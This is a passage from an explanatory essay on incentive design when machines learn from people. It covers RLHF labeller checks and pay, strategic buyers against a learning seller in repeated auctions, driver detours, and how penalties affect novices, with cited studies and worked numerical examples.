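Consistency checks test whether people are careful, not whether they are knowledgeable or honest. A novice with a firm but mistaken belief about the dose would pass, and so would a saboteur who always picks the worse answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) add in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion. Removing the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority judgement of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, so the choice of whom to remove can change what the machine learns.

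The form of payment also matters. If labellers get a bonus for passing a threshold, they can save effort by aiming just above it. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that with such a bonus, the employer's loss from not observing effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is now the number of questions checked. If pay rises steadily with the score, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n. At these rates, checking 400 questions instead of 100 cuts the loss to about 44% of its previous size with the bonus and to 25% with steadily rising pay.

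Employers can also mix questions whose answers they already know into the work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, selected questions for which a reward model gave very confident predictions, so that they would have clear answers but look like ordinary work. In an experiment with 90 online workers, these questions separated accurate from inaccurate workers better than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". A wrong answer doesn't show whether the worker was careless or ignorant, though. And if the reward model learned a mistake that most labellers share, the check will penalise workers who answer correctly.

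### Buyers who know that the seller is learning

Someone who expects a machine to learn from their choices may accept a loss now to influence what it does later. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who repeatedly offers advertising space to the same buyer. The seller names a price each time, and the buyer accepts or refuses. A buyer who refuses prices they would gladly pay teaches the seller that the space is worth little. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2020) reviews other ways buyers can manipulate a seller who learns.

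Suppose each space is worth 1 to the buyer, and the seller asks 0.80 but will drop to 0.20 after ten refusals. Over 100 rounds, a buyer who always accepts gains 100 × 0.20 = 20. A buyer who refuses the first ten offers and then accepts gains 90 × 0.80 = 72. The seller will not see the lost revenue in its records, because no price above 0.20 would have done better against the choices this buyer made. Amin and colleagues therefore measure the seller's loss against what an honest buyer would have paid.

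The buyer's impatience protects the seller. If the buyer values each round at only 80% of the one before, the weights on all the rounds add up to 5, which is the buyer's horizon. Honesty is then worth about 0.20 × 5 = 1 to the buyer, while refusing ten times first is worth about 0.43.

One of the proposed pricing rules starts at the highest price and lowers it by a small fraction after each refusal. With 10,000 rounds, the fraction is about 1%, so a buyer who refuses gives up a purchase for a very small discount. If the buyer has a horizon of 5 and values each space at 1, the seller loses at most about 20% of the possible revenue over 10,000 rounds, and at most about 2% over a million.

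No pricing rule can protect the seller from a fully patient buyer. Amin and colleagues prove that under any rule, some buyer makes the seller lose at least a twelfth of the buyer's horizon. For a patient buyer, the horizon is the whole number of rounds, so the loss never becomes negligible. The seller could learn the buyer's true value from random prices, but using that knowledge gives the buyer a reason to hide the value.

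The reason to mislead disappears when each buyer comes only once, because refusing a price can't affect what that buyer is charged later. A taxi company could copy this by setting each driver's fares from travel times recorded by other drivers. Taking route B slowly would no longer raise the driver's own fare, although drivers could still collude. This approach doesn't work for a labeller who wants to influence a chatbot that everyone uses.

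### Helping novices without driving them away

Changing the fare does not directly give novices the information they need, such as the true travel times. For poor labelling, Liu, Wang and colleagues list updated guidelines and retraining among the standard remedies.

Payments can still help novices gain experience. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, study a company that pays an agent to choose certain options while the agent is still learning what each is worth. The agent's mistakes and experiments add to the company's losses, but the company can pay the agent to try neglected options. Dogan, Shen and Aswani prove that the company's average loss still shrinks towards zero if the agent's wrong choices become rare enough.

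The novice who thinks route A takes 20 minutes almost never tries it. With a bonus worth 6 minutes for using A, this driver would take it on half of all trips. If the novice has driven A only once before and estimates its time by averaging past drives, one normal drive lowers the estimate to 15 minutes. Without any bonus, the novice will then choose A on 27% of trips, and on 66% after a second normal drive.

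Penalties for errors could drive honest novices away. There is little direct evidence on this. Liu, Wang and colleagues allow for labellers refusing the contract in their model, but their result is a theorem, and the experiment by Liu, Cai and colleagues was designed to compare types of check. A simple calculation illustrates the risk. Suppose a job pays 10 plus a bonus of 5 for getting at least 18 of 20 check questions right, and other work pays 12. An expert who is right 95% of the time earns the bonus with probability 0.92, so their expected pay is 14.6. A novice who is right 80% of the time earns it with probability 0.21, so their expected pay is 11.0 and they take the other work. The job loses someone who was making an effort and might have become an expert with paid practice.

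Fines based on automatic detection would also penalize honest people. In the study of Didi trips, a setting that caught over 90% of detours wrongly flagged 10% of normal trips. If 5% of trips were detours, about two-thirds of the fines would go to drivers who had not taken a detour.

Whether penalties make novices hide their uncertainty depends on how heavily admitting it is penalised. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and "not sure" scores 0. A labeller who is 60% confident expects to lose 0.2 points by answering, so they admit they are unsure. If the employer treats "not sure" as a failure and also deducts 2 points for it, the labeller will guess, and the learner will record the guess as a considered judgement.
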